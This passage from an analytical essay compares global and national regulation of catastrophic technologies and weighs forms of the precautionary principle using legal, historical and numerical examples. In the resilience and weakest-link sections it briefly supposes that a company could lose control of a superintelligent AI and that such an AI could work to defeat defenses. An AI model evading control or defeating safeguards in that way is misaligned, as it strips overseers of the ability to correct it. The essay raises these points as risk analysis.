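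Wilson also wanted new courts, because American federal judges generally ask whether expert evidence is testable and whether other scientists accept it. Nobody can test a global catastrophe, and most scientists may think a particular one very unlikely. His example was the failed lawsuits against the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator whose own scientists assessed its risks. He suggested either national "science courts" that would have to consider minority opinions or an international court open to complaints from citizens. For some activities, the developer would have to prove there was no unacceptable risk. These rules would reduce the conflict of interest, but they would also help weak cases. A court using them might have stopped the collider, which has caused no catastrophe.

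Wilson developed several of the ideas Hughes sketched for regulating laboratories. Laboratories doing sufficiently dangerous work would register internationally, give notice of certain projects and open their records to inspectors. Work on the most dangerous engineered pathogens would have to take place at the highest biosafety level. States would limit the number of such laboratories to what regulators could oversee, and would pay for serious damage if their oversight failed. Wilson also supported Church's plan for DNA synthesizers, which people could already buy on sites like eBay.

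The proposed limits on publication were fairly mild. Scientists would remove sensitive details but could publish the rest. In 2011 researchers had engineered a bird flu virus to spread easily among ferrets, and the American advisory board recommended withholding the method but had no legal power to require it.

Wilson would consider barring scientists from synthesizing certain lethal viruses until experts have proved that a vaccine works. But researchers might need the virus to develop the vaccine, so the rule could prevent the defensive work that Hughes wanted to protect.

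Wilson explains much more clearly than Hughes who would make the decisions. He offers less on enforcement, relying on fines, court orders and liability. Governments that never joined the treaty would not owe the fines, and a government that ignored a military threat would be very unlikely to pay them.

### Whether states already have a duty to regulate

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that international law already obliges states to act against the possibility that AI could cause human extinction. If that is right, part of the legal basis for a global regulator exists without a new treaty.

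Druzin and colleagues begin with the precautionary principle, which they regard as a general principle of international law. It developed in environmental law, but agreements on chemicals, biotechnology and food safety have since applied it to human health. In 2011 a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea linked it to the duty of due diligence, the care a state must take to prevent harm. The chamber held that this duty applies even where the scientific evidence is insufficient, as long as there are "plausible indications of potential risks". Druzin and colleagues think the warnings from many leading AI researchers are serious enough for the principle to apply.

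Their other foundation is the right to life. Human rights law binds governments, not companies, but governments must also protect people from dangers that others create. In 2019 the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights, said that states must respond to reasonably foreseeable threats to life. It later considered a complaint against Australia about sea-level rise that might endanger lives 10 to 15 years ahead. The European Court of Human Rights has applied a similar duty to dangerous activities, such as running a waste site or a reservoir near homes. A state must have laws for licensing and supervising such activities. According to the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, a state can also be responsible for serious environmental harm that activities on its territory cause abroad.

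Druzin and colleagues conclude that a country with AI developers must regulate them and cooperate with other states, and that its duty extends to people beyond its borders. Campaigners could test this argument before human rights bodies, as they have with climate change. But even a complete victory would not create a global regulator. States would keep considerable freedom to choose their own methods, and no international inspectors would check the results.

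The main objection is that the legal standing of the precautionary principle is disputed. In a 1998 ruling on hormones in meat, the appeals body of the World Trade Organization (WTO) said that the principle still awaited "authoritative formulation", at least outside environmental law. A WTO panel on genetically modified crops found in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognized it as a principle of general or customary law. The legal scholar Arie Trouwborst argued in 2007 that, in general international law, it applied only to the environment. In 2010 the International Court of Justice declined to use it to reverse the burden of proof in a dispute over pulp mills. Druzin and colleagues would like this reversal for AI developers, but they cite all of these authorities and acknowledge that it lacks sufficient international support.

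Some later decisions support the duty that Druzin and colleagues describe. In 2024 the law of the sea tribunal said that states must apply the precautionary approach to greenhouse gases that pollute the oceans. But that ruling was about the environment, as was the Human Rights Committee's explicit endorsement of precaution. In a case about police protection, the European Court required a "real and immediate risk" to particular people, which would be very hard to show for a hypothetical superintelligence. Druzin and colleagues accept that the human rights system has not yet addressed AI as an existential risk. Their proposed duty is a reasonable extension of existing law, but no court has adopted it.

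A weaker reading of the principle, which permits states to regulate under uncertainty but does not require them to, has more support. In a 2001 case about asbestos, the WTO's appeals body ruled that a government may rely in good faith on a minority scientific opinion from a qualified and respected source. This partly answers Hughes's worry that the ruling on modified crops would make it hard for countries to restrict nanomaterials. A government that wanted to limit a dangerous technology would have a fair defense against a trade complaint. But the weaker reading would not make unwilling governments regulate, which is what Hughes wanted a global agency to do.

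## The case for national rules, competition and resilience

Most writers who prefer national rules accept that technology could cause a global catastrophe, but they disagree with Hughes about how to respond. In *The Tower of Babel Revisited* (2018), the American law professor Craig Lerner argues that a global threat need not have a global solution, and that the opposite view rests on little more than repeating the word "global". He gives six reasons for leaving the response to separate and even competing nations.

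### Lerner's case for separate nations

Lerner doubts that states would agree on a global response, because many catastrophes would hurt them unequally. Global warming might make parts of Russia and Canada more habitable, and he does not expect the people of Yakutsk, a Siberian city with an average January temperature of −38°C, to treat it as urgent. An asteroid ten kilometers wide would probably kill everyone, but a much smaller one is more likely, and Germany, which covers only 0.07 percent of the Earth's surface, faces far less danger from it than China, Japan or the United States. The eruption of a giant supervolcano would threaten every country, but nobody could stop it, so states would have nothing to agree on. He expects the countries with the most to gain from AI and nanotechnology to be the least willing to give up control.

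This argument works better for climate change than for these technologies. No country would benefit from an engineered pandemic, but governments could disagree about how likely one is, and the profits from risky research would go mainly to whoever leads it. Lerner also thought that AI experiments were too cheap for anyone to police, but like Hughes's view of AI, this is out of date for frontier models.

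He also fears that people in a single global institution would all come to think alike. Institutions tend to reward analysts who agree with their superiors, and dissenters often have no influence left by the time events prove them right. In 1983 a CIA analyst wrote a memo suggesting that the Soviet Union's end could be near, citing its low birth rate and crumbling economy, but almost nobody agreed with him. American analysts failed to imagine the attacks of September 11, 2001, and Israel did not foresee the attack of 1973 even though enemy tanks were gathering at its borders. All these mistakes happened inside national governments. They are a good reason to have several independent groups of analysts, but a global agency could consult several groups too.

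Uniform rules would also make it harder to learn which rules work. Lerner borrows the American idea that states can serve as laboratories, each trying its own regulations so that others can copy the best ones. Countries could learn this way which rules prevent small laboratory accidents, if these happen often enough to count, but not which rules prevent human extinction. Lerner makes an exception for an apocalyptic health crisis, where he thinks a decisive cure would most likely come from centralized government planning.

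Lerner sees value in separate teams duplicating work, which critics of decentralization complain about. If ten independent teams of five people each have a 10 percent chance of solving a problem, the chance that at least one team succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. He believes that all fifty people working together would do considerably worse, although he has no figure for them. The teams also have to be independent. The space shuttle *Challenger* had several seals on its booster rockets in case one failed, but freezing weather affected all of them in the same way. Backups are more reliable when their designers have different cultures and assumptions, and Lerner thinks dispersed groups are more likely than a global body to provide this variety.

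Lerner also argues that national governments are more accountable than a global one would be. Voters can remove a national government, but it is unclear who could remove the officials of a global one, and he worries that such officials might become tyrants. He also thinks that clear responsibility makes governments more decisive. NASA, which answers to the US Congress, has done most of the work of finding dangerous asteroids, and he doubts that many people would trust a UN committee to deflect one. His other main example, the American project to build the atomic bomb, is much less convincing, because the project was secret, so voters could not judge it, and it created one of the dangers that a global regulator would have to control. A more general problem with his argument is that a government answers only to its own citizens. If an accident in one country killed people everywhere, most of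 the victims would have had no vote on that country's safety rules.

Finally, Lerner thinks that people work harder for the glory of their own group than for humanity. The United States went to the Moon to beat the Soviet Union, and President Kennedy said in 1962 that "we intend to be first". Charles Darwin hurried to publish his theory of natural selection so that Alfred Wallace would not get the credit. Rivalry produces inventions quickly, but it can also lead people to neglect safety, as in Bostrom's example of a race to superintelligence, though this matters less in a race to develop a vaccine.

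For AI, Lerner recommends voluntary guidelines like those biologists drew up for genetic engineering in 1975 at Asilomar, California. He thinks computer scientists might accept them to avoid stricter government rules. But earlier in the article he doubts that scientists would give up pioneering experiments unless a government prohibited them, and the two views are hard to reconcile.

### Thierer on what great powers will accept

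Thierer (2023), in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, argues less from the virtues of competition than from power politics. He works at the R Street Institute, an American research group that favors free markets. In his view, "No major global power is going to preemptively tie its hands" while its adversaries improve their AI. More than 30 countries refused to sign the 1997 treaty banning landmines, including the United States, China, Russia and India. By the time he wrote, several military powers had also opposed a ban on autonomous weapons. He warns of "risk substitution", or replacing one danger with another. A country that gave up military AI might reduce the risk of an accident but leave itself open to attack.

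Most countries did join the landmine treaty, but the largest military powers, whose agreement would matter most for AI, did not. Events in September 2026 also mostly fit Thierer's prediction. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay calling for a slowdown in AI development, and OpenAI and xAI supported him. *Beijing calls the AI slowdown a Cold War playbook* (Linford, 2026) reports that Washington rejected the call and that China's foreign ministry dismissed the essay as "fearmongering". The essay had also urged Washington to impede China, which gave Beijing another reason to object.

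However, the two governments had not ruled out talks. According to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), concern about catastrophic risks had put AI at the top of the agenda for the presidents' next meeting. AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026) argues that a country considering a slowdown must seriously try to secure matching restraint from China. Thierer's claim is most convincing when a state would have to hold back first and alone, and weaker against a deal in which both sides hold back together.

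Thierer's proposals for governing AI rely heavily on soft law, meaning standards, guidelines and pledges that no court enforces. His model is the internet, whose engineers developed technical standards through "rough consensus" and constant revision instead of a treaty. He would also have governments keep talking, as Washington and Moscow did over their Cold War hotline, and let small coalitions act where larger groups cannot agree. Winter and Bullock's *Radical Optionality* presents him as an advocate of leaving AI to the market, and objects that competition can lead companies to spend too little on safety and that markets deal poorly with harm to people outside a transaction. The objection is sound, but Thierer does not want to leave everything to the market.

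Thierer even sees a possible role for an international AI body modeled on the IAEA, which could write voluntary standards and certify developers that follow them. Developers could ignore this body, so it would be much weaker than the regulator Hughes wanted. Against hostile states, Thierer would use narrow export controls and, in limited cases, action by one or two countries. His example is Stuxnet, a computer virus, probably made by the United States and Israel, that disabled Iranian uranium enrichment equipment. He is unsure how much it delayed Iran, and he warns that such sabotage could escalate into a wider conflict. His policy avoids a global regulator but could still lead to the use of force.

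Thierer also cites the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who predicted in 1951 that human life would end before the close of the century unless, among other possibilities, the world united under one government with all the major weapons. No such government emerged, and humanity survived. Thierer treats this as a warning against extreme proposals, but surviving once does not prove that the danger was small. A 20 percent chance of nuclear catastrophe would still have left an 80 percent chance of avoiding it. He also concedes that nobody can say how much treaties limited nuclear weapons and how much their cost did. If cost was the main reason, technologies that are cheap to copy will need stronger controls than nuclear weapons did.

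### Institutions and resilience

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, focus mainly on how AI changes society and less on which government should regulate it. They consider advanced AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think the pace of its effects will depend more on how fast people and organizations change than on the technology itself. In April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor set out an earlier version of this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute), which compared AI to electricity and the internet.

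Kapoor and colleagues think too few people take seriously both AI and the obstacles that usually slow a new technology. This position is the "missing quadrant" on a chart of opinions about AI. Many heads of AI companies expect superintelligence to overcome the obstacles. Some of the industry's strongest critics expect the same, so they concentrate on slowing AI down. Other people understand the obstacles well but want to protect existing professions and rules from change. In medicine, for instance, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues would ask how regulators could make testing faster without giving up its purpose, perhaps through more computer simulation.

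They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they do not want to rely only on keeping AI out of the wrong hands. They also do not want to rely only on alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. They favor many kinds of defense and call resilience the most neglected.

The argument about institutions is a good reason to doubt that AI will transform medicine overnight. It is less reassuring about deliberate attacks, because a terrorist who makes a virus does not have to wait for clinical trials. Attackers face different obstacles, such as acquiring laboratory skill and materials.

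How much time institutions will have to adapt also matters. Kapoor and colleagues report that expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected research papers written by leading AI agents. This is consistent with METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic, which concerned well-defined tasks, while the papers were a test of open-ended research. But if AI becomes good at open-ended research too, institutions may have to change much faster than they are used to.

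### When independent efforts help

Lerner's argument for redundancy depends on what the independent groups are trying to do. If five countries each have a 50 percent chance of deflecting an asteroid, the chance that all of them fail is 0.5⁵, or about 3 percent, so the Earth has about a 97 percent chance of escaping. But suppose five developers work on a dangerous technology, and each has a 5 percent chance of accidentally causing a global catastrophe. The chance that none of them causes one is 0.95⁵, or about 77 percent, which leaves about a 23 percent chance of at least one catastrophe.

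Preventing a global accident is a weakest-link problem. Everyone's safety depends on the least careful actor, so additional developers of a dangerous technology make the world less safe. Deflecting an asteroid, by contrast, is a best-effort problem, in which one success protects everyone and additional missions make the world safer.

Developers would not all be equally careful in practice, and the differences matter:

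| Risk of a global accident from each of five developers | Chance of at least one accident |
|---|---|
| 5% for all five | 23% |
| 1% for four, 5% for the fifth | 9% |
| 1% for four, 30% for the fifth | 33% |
| 1% for all five | 5% |

The table shows that strict rules in four countries would cut the danger from 23 to 9 percent even if the fifth country changed nothing. So the claim Lerner attributes to his opponents, that anything short of complete agreement offers no real prospect of success, can be an exaggeration. But the fifth developer would account for more than half of the remaining danger. If that developer were reckless, the world would be in more danger than before, even though the other four were careful.

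These calculations assume that the risks are independent and stay the same. If all five asteroid missions used the same faulty rocket, five would be no better than one. Competition might also make developers hurry. If it doubled each developer's risk from 5 to 10 percent, the chance of at least one accident would rise from 23 to 41 percent.

For most dangerous technologies, prevention is a weakest-link problem, meaning that one actor could cause a catastrophe even if all the others are careful. A single laboratory could release an engineered pathogen or create mirror bacteria, a single company could lose control of a superintelligent AI, and a single group could release self-replicating nanomachines. Similarly, any nuclear-armed state could start a nuclear war. Climate change does not fit this pattern well, because the damage depends on the total emissions of all countries.

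Lerner's strongest examples, finding asteroids and reaching the Moon, are best-effort problems, and so is inventing a vaccine. So the same threat can call for different arrangements at different stages. Avoiding a laboratory leak depends on the least careful laboratory, but after a leak, the fastest vaccine developer could help people everywhere. Likewise, if one company discovered a reliable way to control advanced AI, others could copy it, but the world would be safe only if all of them used it.

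### Answers to the weakest-link problem

Supporters of decentralization can reply that a weakest-link problem does not make a global regulator easier to achieve. A powerful state that refuses to regulate its laboratories would probably refuse inspectors too, so the regulator would leave the same gap. This reply is strong when the holdout is a great power, but weaker when a country has lax rules because it lacks money or expertise, since that country might welcome international help.

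National rules can also become similar without a treaty. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares American state bills on frontier AI with foreign approaches and finds four recurring requirements: developers must have a safety plan, publish at least part of it, test for dangerous capabilities and take steps to prevent catastrophic outcomes. If only a few countries have companies able to build frontier models, similar rules in those countries could cover much of the danger.

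Similar rules would not guarantee similar enforcement. Bailey (2026), in *America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance*, complains that the United States has no reliable way to measure the risks of frontier AI and no agreed process for acting on them. Thierer, in R Street Institute's *Washington's strategy to fight the threat of Chinese AI is still missing* (2026), calls the American situation "the worst of all worlds" and blames arbitrary decisions and a dysfunctional Congress. Developers may also move to the country with the most welcoming rules. Thierer raises this as an objection to international controls, but it applies at least as much to national ones.

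Another reply is that a global regulator could make the same mistake everywhere. If its experts wrongly judged an experiment safe, every country might allow it, whereas an independent national regulator might notice the error. This is a real advantage, but it would protect the world only if the country that noticed the danger could persuade or force the others to stop.

Resilience offers more, because it can limit the harm from an accident without the cooperation of whoever caused it. Suppose again that five developers each have a 5 percent chance of an accident, but that defenses have an independent 80 percent chance of stopping each accident from becoming a global catastrophe. Each developer's chance of causing a catastrophe falls to 1 percent, and the combined chance falls from 23 to 5 percent, the same improvement as cutting every developer's accident risk to 1 percent.

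Evidence would have to show that defenses can work that well. They might work against a disease for which scientists could quickly make a vaccine, but they are much less likely to work that well against mirror bacteria, given WHO's doubts, or against a superintelligent AI that could work to defeat them. With threats like these, a single failure could cause a global catastrophe, and strict rules in most countries would not protect the world from a reckless developer in another.

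## How much precaution an uncertain catastrophe justifies

Strict rules have immediate drawbacks, while the catastrophe they guard against may never happen. Regulators could weigh those drawbacks against the probability of catastrophe if they knew it, but for a new technology they usually don't. The precautionary principle is the best-known guide to acting without that knowledge.

### Weak and strong precaution

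The most quoted weak version of the precautionary principle comes from the Rio Declaration, which a UN conference on the environment produced in 1992. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives the wording: where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", a lack of full scientific certainty must not be "a reason for postponing cost-effective measures to prevent environmental degradation". As Wilson pointed out, such wording does not oblige anyone to act. It also covers only cost-effective measures.

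About 35 scientists, lawyers, policy makers and environmentalists wrote a stronger version at the Wingspread conference in 1998. When an activity threatens health or the environment, they wanted precautions "even if some cause and effect relationships are not fully established scientifically". They also put the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. Under the Rio wording, a government could not refuse to restrict mirror bacteria merely because nobody had proved them harmful. Under the Wingspread wording, a laboratory that wanted to make them would have to prove them safe. (Whether states have a legal duty to take precautions is the separate question that Druzin and colleagues raised.)

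Neither wording specifies how serious a threat must be or how good the evidence for it must be. Almost any new product poses some threat to health, so a strong principle with no threshold would apply to nearly all of them. Later writers therefore designed versions that apply only to catastrophes.

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2006), in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, defended special precautions against worst cases that could be catastrophic. He gave three reasons. People sometimes underestimate the expected loss from a catastrophe. Politicians may delay precautions without good reason when the costs are immediate and the benefits come much later. And regulators may not know the probabilities at all. Only the last reason goes beyond ordinary cost-benefit analysis, since the other two are reasons to do that analysis properly.

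The philosopher Stephen Gardiner concentrated on the case of unknown probabilities. He started from a rule called maximin, under which one compares the worst outcome of each option and picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In his example, option A brings either $100 or a bullet, and option B brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Someone with no idea of the odds would sensibly choose B. But maximin is a bad rule in general, because someone who followed it would give up any gain, however large, to avoid a slightly worse outcome. Gardiner therefore borrowed conditions from the political philosopher John Rawls and limited the rule to cases in which:

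- nobody can give reliable probabilities for the outcomes;
- the people deciding care relatively little about what they could gain beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees;
- the other options have unacceptable worst outcomes;
- the threats are realistic.

Mirror bacteria come close to meeting all four conditions. Other methods can provide their main benefit, and biologists can explain how the bacteria might cause a disaster. Superintelligence does not meet the second condition for anyone who expects it to cure major diseases.

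In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, Sunstein (2024) argues that this condition is also the rule's main weakness. If people give up almost nothing by taking a precaution, they should obviously take it, and the rule is trivial. Gardiner thought climate change met the condition because the world economy could manage the cost of stabilizing emissions. Sunstein answers that drastic cuts would raise energy prices and probably increase poverty and unemployment, and that nobody should care "very little" about those effects. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) makes a different objection, arguing that a handful of practices from navigation match people's intuitions better than Gardiner's rule, and that precaution can't be ranked on a single scale from weak to strong.

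Sunstein keeps a modest version of the idea. Even without probabilities, regulators can often judge how much worse the worst case is than the alternatives, and how much they would lose by avoiding it. Suppose allowing a technology could bring either $2 billion a year in net benefits or a net loss of $10 million. Regulators following maximin would ban it, which would be foolish because a society can easily absorb a loss of $10 million. If the possible loss were a billion lives, the same comparison would favor caution.

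### Expected loss and the Trinity test

The usual alternative is to multiply the probability of a harm by its size and compare this expected loss with the cost of prevention. The first atomic test, code-named Trinity, is the most famous decision that seems to call for this calculation. In 1942, Edward Teller raised the worry that the heat of the bomb might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse and release enough energy to keep the reaction going. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon head the bomb laboratory, took the question to Arthur Compton.

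The figure of three in a million comes from a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck. According to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, Buck wrote that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporizing the Earth had been higher than that, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower.

About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so the expected loss at the threshold was

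2.3 × 10⁹ × 3 × 10⁻⁶ = 6,900 deaths.

Adding the eight billion or so people alive today, nearly all of them born since, raises the figure to about 31,000, and counting every later generation would raise it much further. Someone who considered only the people then living could have approved the test if the bomb seemed likely to save more than 7,000 lives on balance, but would have needed a far better reason if they also counted those people's descendants.

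Compton's reported reasoning does not fit this calculation well. He told Buck that it would be better to live as slaves of the Nazis than to risk ending humanity. That is maximin reasoning, which would forbid the test at a risk of one in a billion as well as three in a million, as long as the threat was realistic. But the threshold implies that he would accept some risk of extinction. Germany had also surrendered by July 1945, so Nazi rule was no longer the alternative.

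The anecdote is also poorly attested. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* (2023) questions how much of Buck's interview took place, because many of her quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word. Horgan's retelling in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* changes the number to one in three million, nine times smaller than Buck's figure. The physicist Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical work on the bomb, said that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton. "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible," he wrote in reply to a later article that repeated her figure.

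Bethe was right about the atmosphere, but the evidence in 1945 was weaker than his words suggest. Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, note that nobody had yet measured how readily the relevant nuclei fuse, so physicists could not strictly rule out ignition. In 1946 Teller and two colleagues wrote a report showing that the hot air would always lose energy faster than fusion could supply it. Even they called further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. Oak Ridge National Laboratory made the measurements in the 1950s, using an accelerator it had built for the purpose, and found fusion even less likely than Teller's group had assumed. Hughes therefore slightly overstated the case in writing that the team had proved ignition impossible before the test.

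Even when a calculation puts the risk at zero, the calculation may be wrong, as it was for the yield of Castle Bravo. Suppose the physicists in 1945 had been 99.9 percent sure of their argument that a nuclear explosion could not ignite the atmosphere, and that ignition would have had a one-in-a-thousand chance if the argument had failed. The total risk would then have been one in a million, or 2,300 expected deaths. But both probabilities are invented, and nobody in 1945 had a good way to estimate them.

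### When the worst outcomes dominate the sum

An expected loss can depend mostly on outcomes that almost certainly won't happen. Whether it does depends on how fast the probability falls as the harm grows. In the table below, each row shows an outcome ten times as deadly as the one before. At each step, the probability falls to a fifth of its previous value in the slow case and to a hundredth in the fast case. The numbers are only illustrations.

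| Deaths | Probability (slow fall) | Expected deaths | Probability (fast fall) | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
| 10 million | 1 in 500 | 20,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 100 million | 1 in 2,500 | 40,000 | 1 in 1 million | 100 |
| 1 billion | 1 in 12,500 | 80,000 | 1 in 100 million | 10 |

The least likely disaster accounts for more than half of the expected deaths in the slow case, but an analyst could ignore it in the fast case. Statisticians say the slow case has a "fat tail".

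The economist Martin Weitzman took this much further in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). He assumed that an extra unit of consumption is worth *C*^(−η) to people whose consumption is *C*, where η is a positive number. The extra unit is therefore worth more to poorer people, and its value grows without limit as *C* approaches zero. If *Y* is the future change in the logarithm of consumption, the amount people today should give up to secure one more unit for the future is proportional to the average value of *e*^(−η*Y*).

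If *Y* follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, with a known spread, that average is finite. But when Weitzman allowed for people having to estimate the spread from limited data, the bell curve became a Student *t* distribution, in which the probability of extreme outcomes falls only as a power of their size. As *Y* becomes very negative, *e*^(−η*Y*) grows exponentially, which is faster than any power can shrink. The average is therefore infinite, and people should pay almost anything to reduce the danger. Weitzman called this the "dismal theorem". He did not take the infinity literally, and he put a limit on how bad things could get, but the answer then depends heavily on where he set it.

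William Nordhaus, another climate economist, made the main criticism in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011). He showed that the theorem holds only under special conditions, including the assumption that the value of an extra unit of consumption rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. A society with such preferences would give up nearly all its income to remove a tiny chance of ruin, which no society does.

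Nordhaus's criticism rebuts the infinite result, but fat tails can still matter a great deal. Even though the table stops at a billion deaths, its last row dominates the slow case. Data on past disasters rarely show how fast the probability falls at the far end of the tail. Dangers other than climate change may also have fat tails. Sunstein asks readers to imagine a society that faces 10, 20 or 1,000 potentially catastrophic hazards and cannot assign a probability to any of them. If each justified almost unlimited spending, the society would run out of money before it had addressed them all.

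### Risks on both sides

In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) called the strong version of the principle "literally paralyzing", because regulation and inaction both create risks. For example, risky pathogen experiments and bans on them can both leave people exposed to a pandemic. A regulator who required proof that each option was safe could approve neither the research nor the ban.

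Even formal rules for cautious choice can conflict. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a dying lake that people might save by adding iron acetate, which would harm the animals that drink from it. Let the death of the lake count as −12 and the harm to the animals as −5. Scientists disagree about whether the treatment would work, whether the lake would recover without it, or whether the lake would die in any case:

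| | Treatment works | Lake recovers anyway | Lake dies anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron acetate | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 |

Under maximin, people do nothing, because −12 is better than −17. Another cautious rule, minimax regret, has people minimize the largest gap between what they get and what they could have got by choosing differently. That gap is 7 points for doing nothing and 5 points for treating the lake, so under this rule they add the iron acetate.

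The objection doesn't apply to the weak Rio version, which only stops governments from citing uncertainty as an excuse for inaction. Gardiner's rule still works when one option has a clearly better worst case, as with mirror bacteria. But if both options could end in a global catastrophe, maximin doesn't help regulators choose between them, and they have to judge which catastrophe is more likely.

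### Invented probabilities

If a harm is large enough, almost any probability of it produces an alarming expected loss. Suppose that human extinction would prevent a million billion future lives. A one-in-a-billion chance of extinction then amounts to an expected loss of a million lives, and a one-in-a-trillion chance to an expected loss of a thousand. Nobody can tell these two probabilities apart by evidence, but the choice between them could decide a policy.

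Some economists think people can assign a probability to any event. Milton Friedman treated everyone as if they did, and held that an observer could work out these probabilities from their choices. Sunstein replies that making choices doesn't require knowing the real odds, since his two Labradors make choices about cars and strangers without that knowledge. He also quotes the philosopher Jon Elster, who observed that a political scientist could name a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but that nobody would act on it.

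Defenders of precaution answer that only realistic threats should count. The philosopher Jeroen Hopster reports that all scholars of the principle seem to agree on this. David Resnik proposed that a threat is plausible if scientific arguments support it, such as a known mechanism, a precedent or a close analogy. This test would exclude many invented disasters. It would have included atmospheric ignition in 1942, when physicists had found a possible mechanism, and excluded it once they had measured the reactions. The test is useful, but it brings back a rough judgment of probability, because calling a threat unrealistic means judging it very unlikely.

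Regulators can often decide whether to take a precaution knowing only a range for the probability of catastrophe. Sunstein thinks that complete ignorance of probabilities is rare, and that regulators can often say that a risk lies, for example, between 1 and 5 percent. They can then work out how much a precaution must lower the probability to be worthwhile. If a precaution would cause 1,200 deaths and the catastrophe would kill 1.2 billion people, the precaution is worthwhile if it lowers the probability by more than one in a million. Regulators need only good reason to think that the reduction is above or below that threshold.

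### When caution kills

Elster once applied worst-case reasoning to nuclear power, assuming that the alternatives had equally good best outcomes. Sunstein thinks the example has not held up well. After the accident at Fukushima, Japan, in March 2011, reactors were closed, and economists could measure some of what Elster's assumption left out.

Nuclear power had supplied about 30 percent of Japan's electricity but stopped within 14 months, according to World Nuclear News' *Japan nuclear shutdown did 'more harm than good', study finds*. Utilities burned imported fossil fuels instead, and prices rose, more steeply in regions that had depended more on reactors. In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019) used these regional differences to estimate the effect of the price increases. They found that people used less electricity and that more of them died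 in very cold weather. They estimated at least 1,280 additional deaths between 2011 and 2014 in 21 large cities, which held 28 percent of the population.

Neidell and colleagues concluded that the shutdown had killed more people than the accident. Their research brief put the accident's toll at 1,362 deaths, 1,232 from the evacuation and a projected 130 from radiation. The estimate of deaths from the shutdown in the 21 cities is slightly lower than that, so the conclusion depends on extending the result to the whole country, which would give about 4,600. Rural areas may differ from large cities in climate, age and heating. The summary of the later version, *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production*, keeps the finding about cold weather but drops the comparison with the accident.

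That comparison was the wrong one for judging the policy anyway, because closing the other reactors could not save anyone from an accident that had already happened. The shutdown should be judged against the accidents it might have prevented, which the study did not estimate. On the other hand, most of the accident's toll came from the evacuation, which was also a precaution. *Energy Saving May Kill* (Guojun He and Takanao Tanaka, 2023) supports the study's basic mechanism. It found that Japan's campaigns to save electricity after the accident raised deaths on very hot days, mainly because people used less air conditioning.

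Germany closed eight of its seventeen reactors within months of the 2011 Fukushima accident and the rest by 2023. *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, by Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha, used hourly power plant data and a machine-learning model to estimate how each plant would have run if the reactors had stayed open. Coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost power. The first version, from 2019, estimated that the additional air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year and that the phase-out cost $12 billion a year in total. The 2022 version put the cost at between €3 billion and €8 billion a year.

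Unlike the Japanese study, this one compared the cost with the benefit of avoiding future accidents, and found the cost to be much larger. The result depends on what Germany would have done without the phase-out. If the phase-out sped up investment in wind and solar power, as its supporters argue, the cost was lower than estimated. The deaths are also a statistical estimate based on the usual relation between pollution and mortality, and the individual victims can't be identified.

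Together the studies are good evidence that a precaution can kill a thousand or more people without anyone noticing. They are weaker evidence against precautions meant to prevent a global catastrophe, because a reactor accident is a much smaller danger. A policy that killed 1,100 people a year would still be justified if it lowered the yearly chance of a catastrophe that would kill 1.2 billion by more than about one in a million.

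### What delay can buy

A society can usually survive the losses from excessive caution and correct the mistake. Japan has restarted some of its reactors, though this did nothing for the people who had died. After human extinction, nobody would be left to correct the mistake. Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, used this difference to argue that regulators should sometimes buy an "option", as an investor does, by accepting some loss now to keep the ability to prevent an irreversible harm later, when they know more about its size and likelihood.

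A simple example shows when waiting is worth its price. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that a new technology would kill 1.2 billion people. Using it at once means 12 million expected deaths. Waiting five years would cost a million lives through missed benefits, but tests in that time would have a 90 percent chance of revealing the danger if it exists. The expected loss from waiting is the million lives plus a tenth of 12 million, or 2.2 million in all. Waiting is clearly better. But if the initial chance of danger were one in 10,000, immediate use would mean 120,000 expected deaths and waiting more than a million. The two choices are equal when the chance is a little under one in a thousand. (The example ignores the benefits that people would lose for good if the tests revealed a danger.)

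Delay has no advantage if nobody learns anything during it. In the example, waiting without tests would add a million deaths without reducing the risk, if people used the technology afterwards. A moratorium therefore needs a research program that can answer the question that prompted it. The Manhattan Project got part of this benefit with almost no delay, because physicists could check Teller's idea while engineers were still building the bomb. Waiting for the accelerator measurements would have postponed the test by years.

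Regulation can come too late as well. Until 2023, the US government's guidance allowed regulators to put off a decision while they gathered data, but warned that delay had its own costs. Sunstein notes that the ignorance that makes waiting attractive also prevents anyone from calculating whether it is worthwhile.

### How far expert estimates diverge

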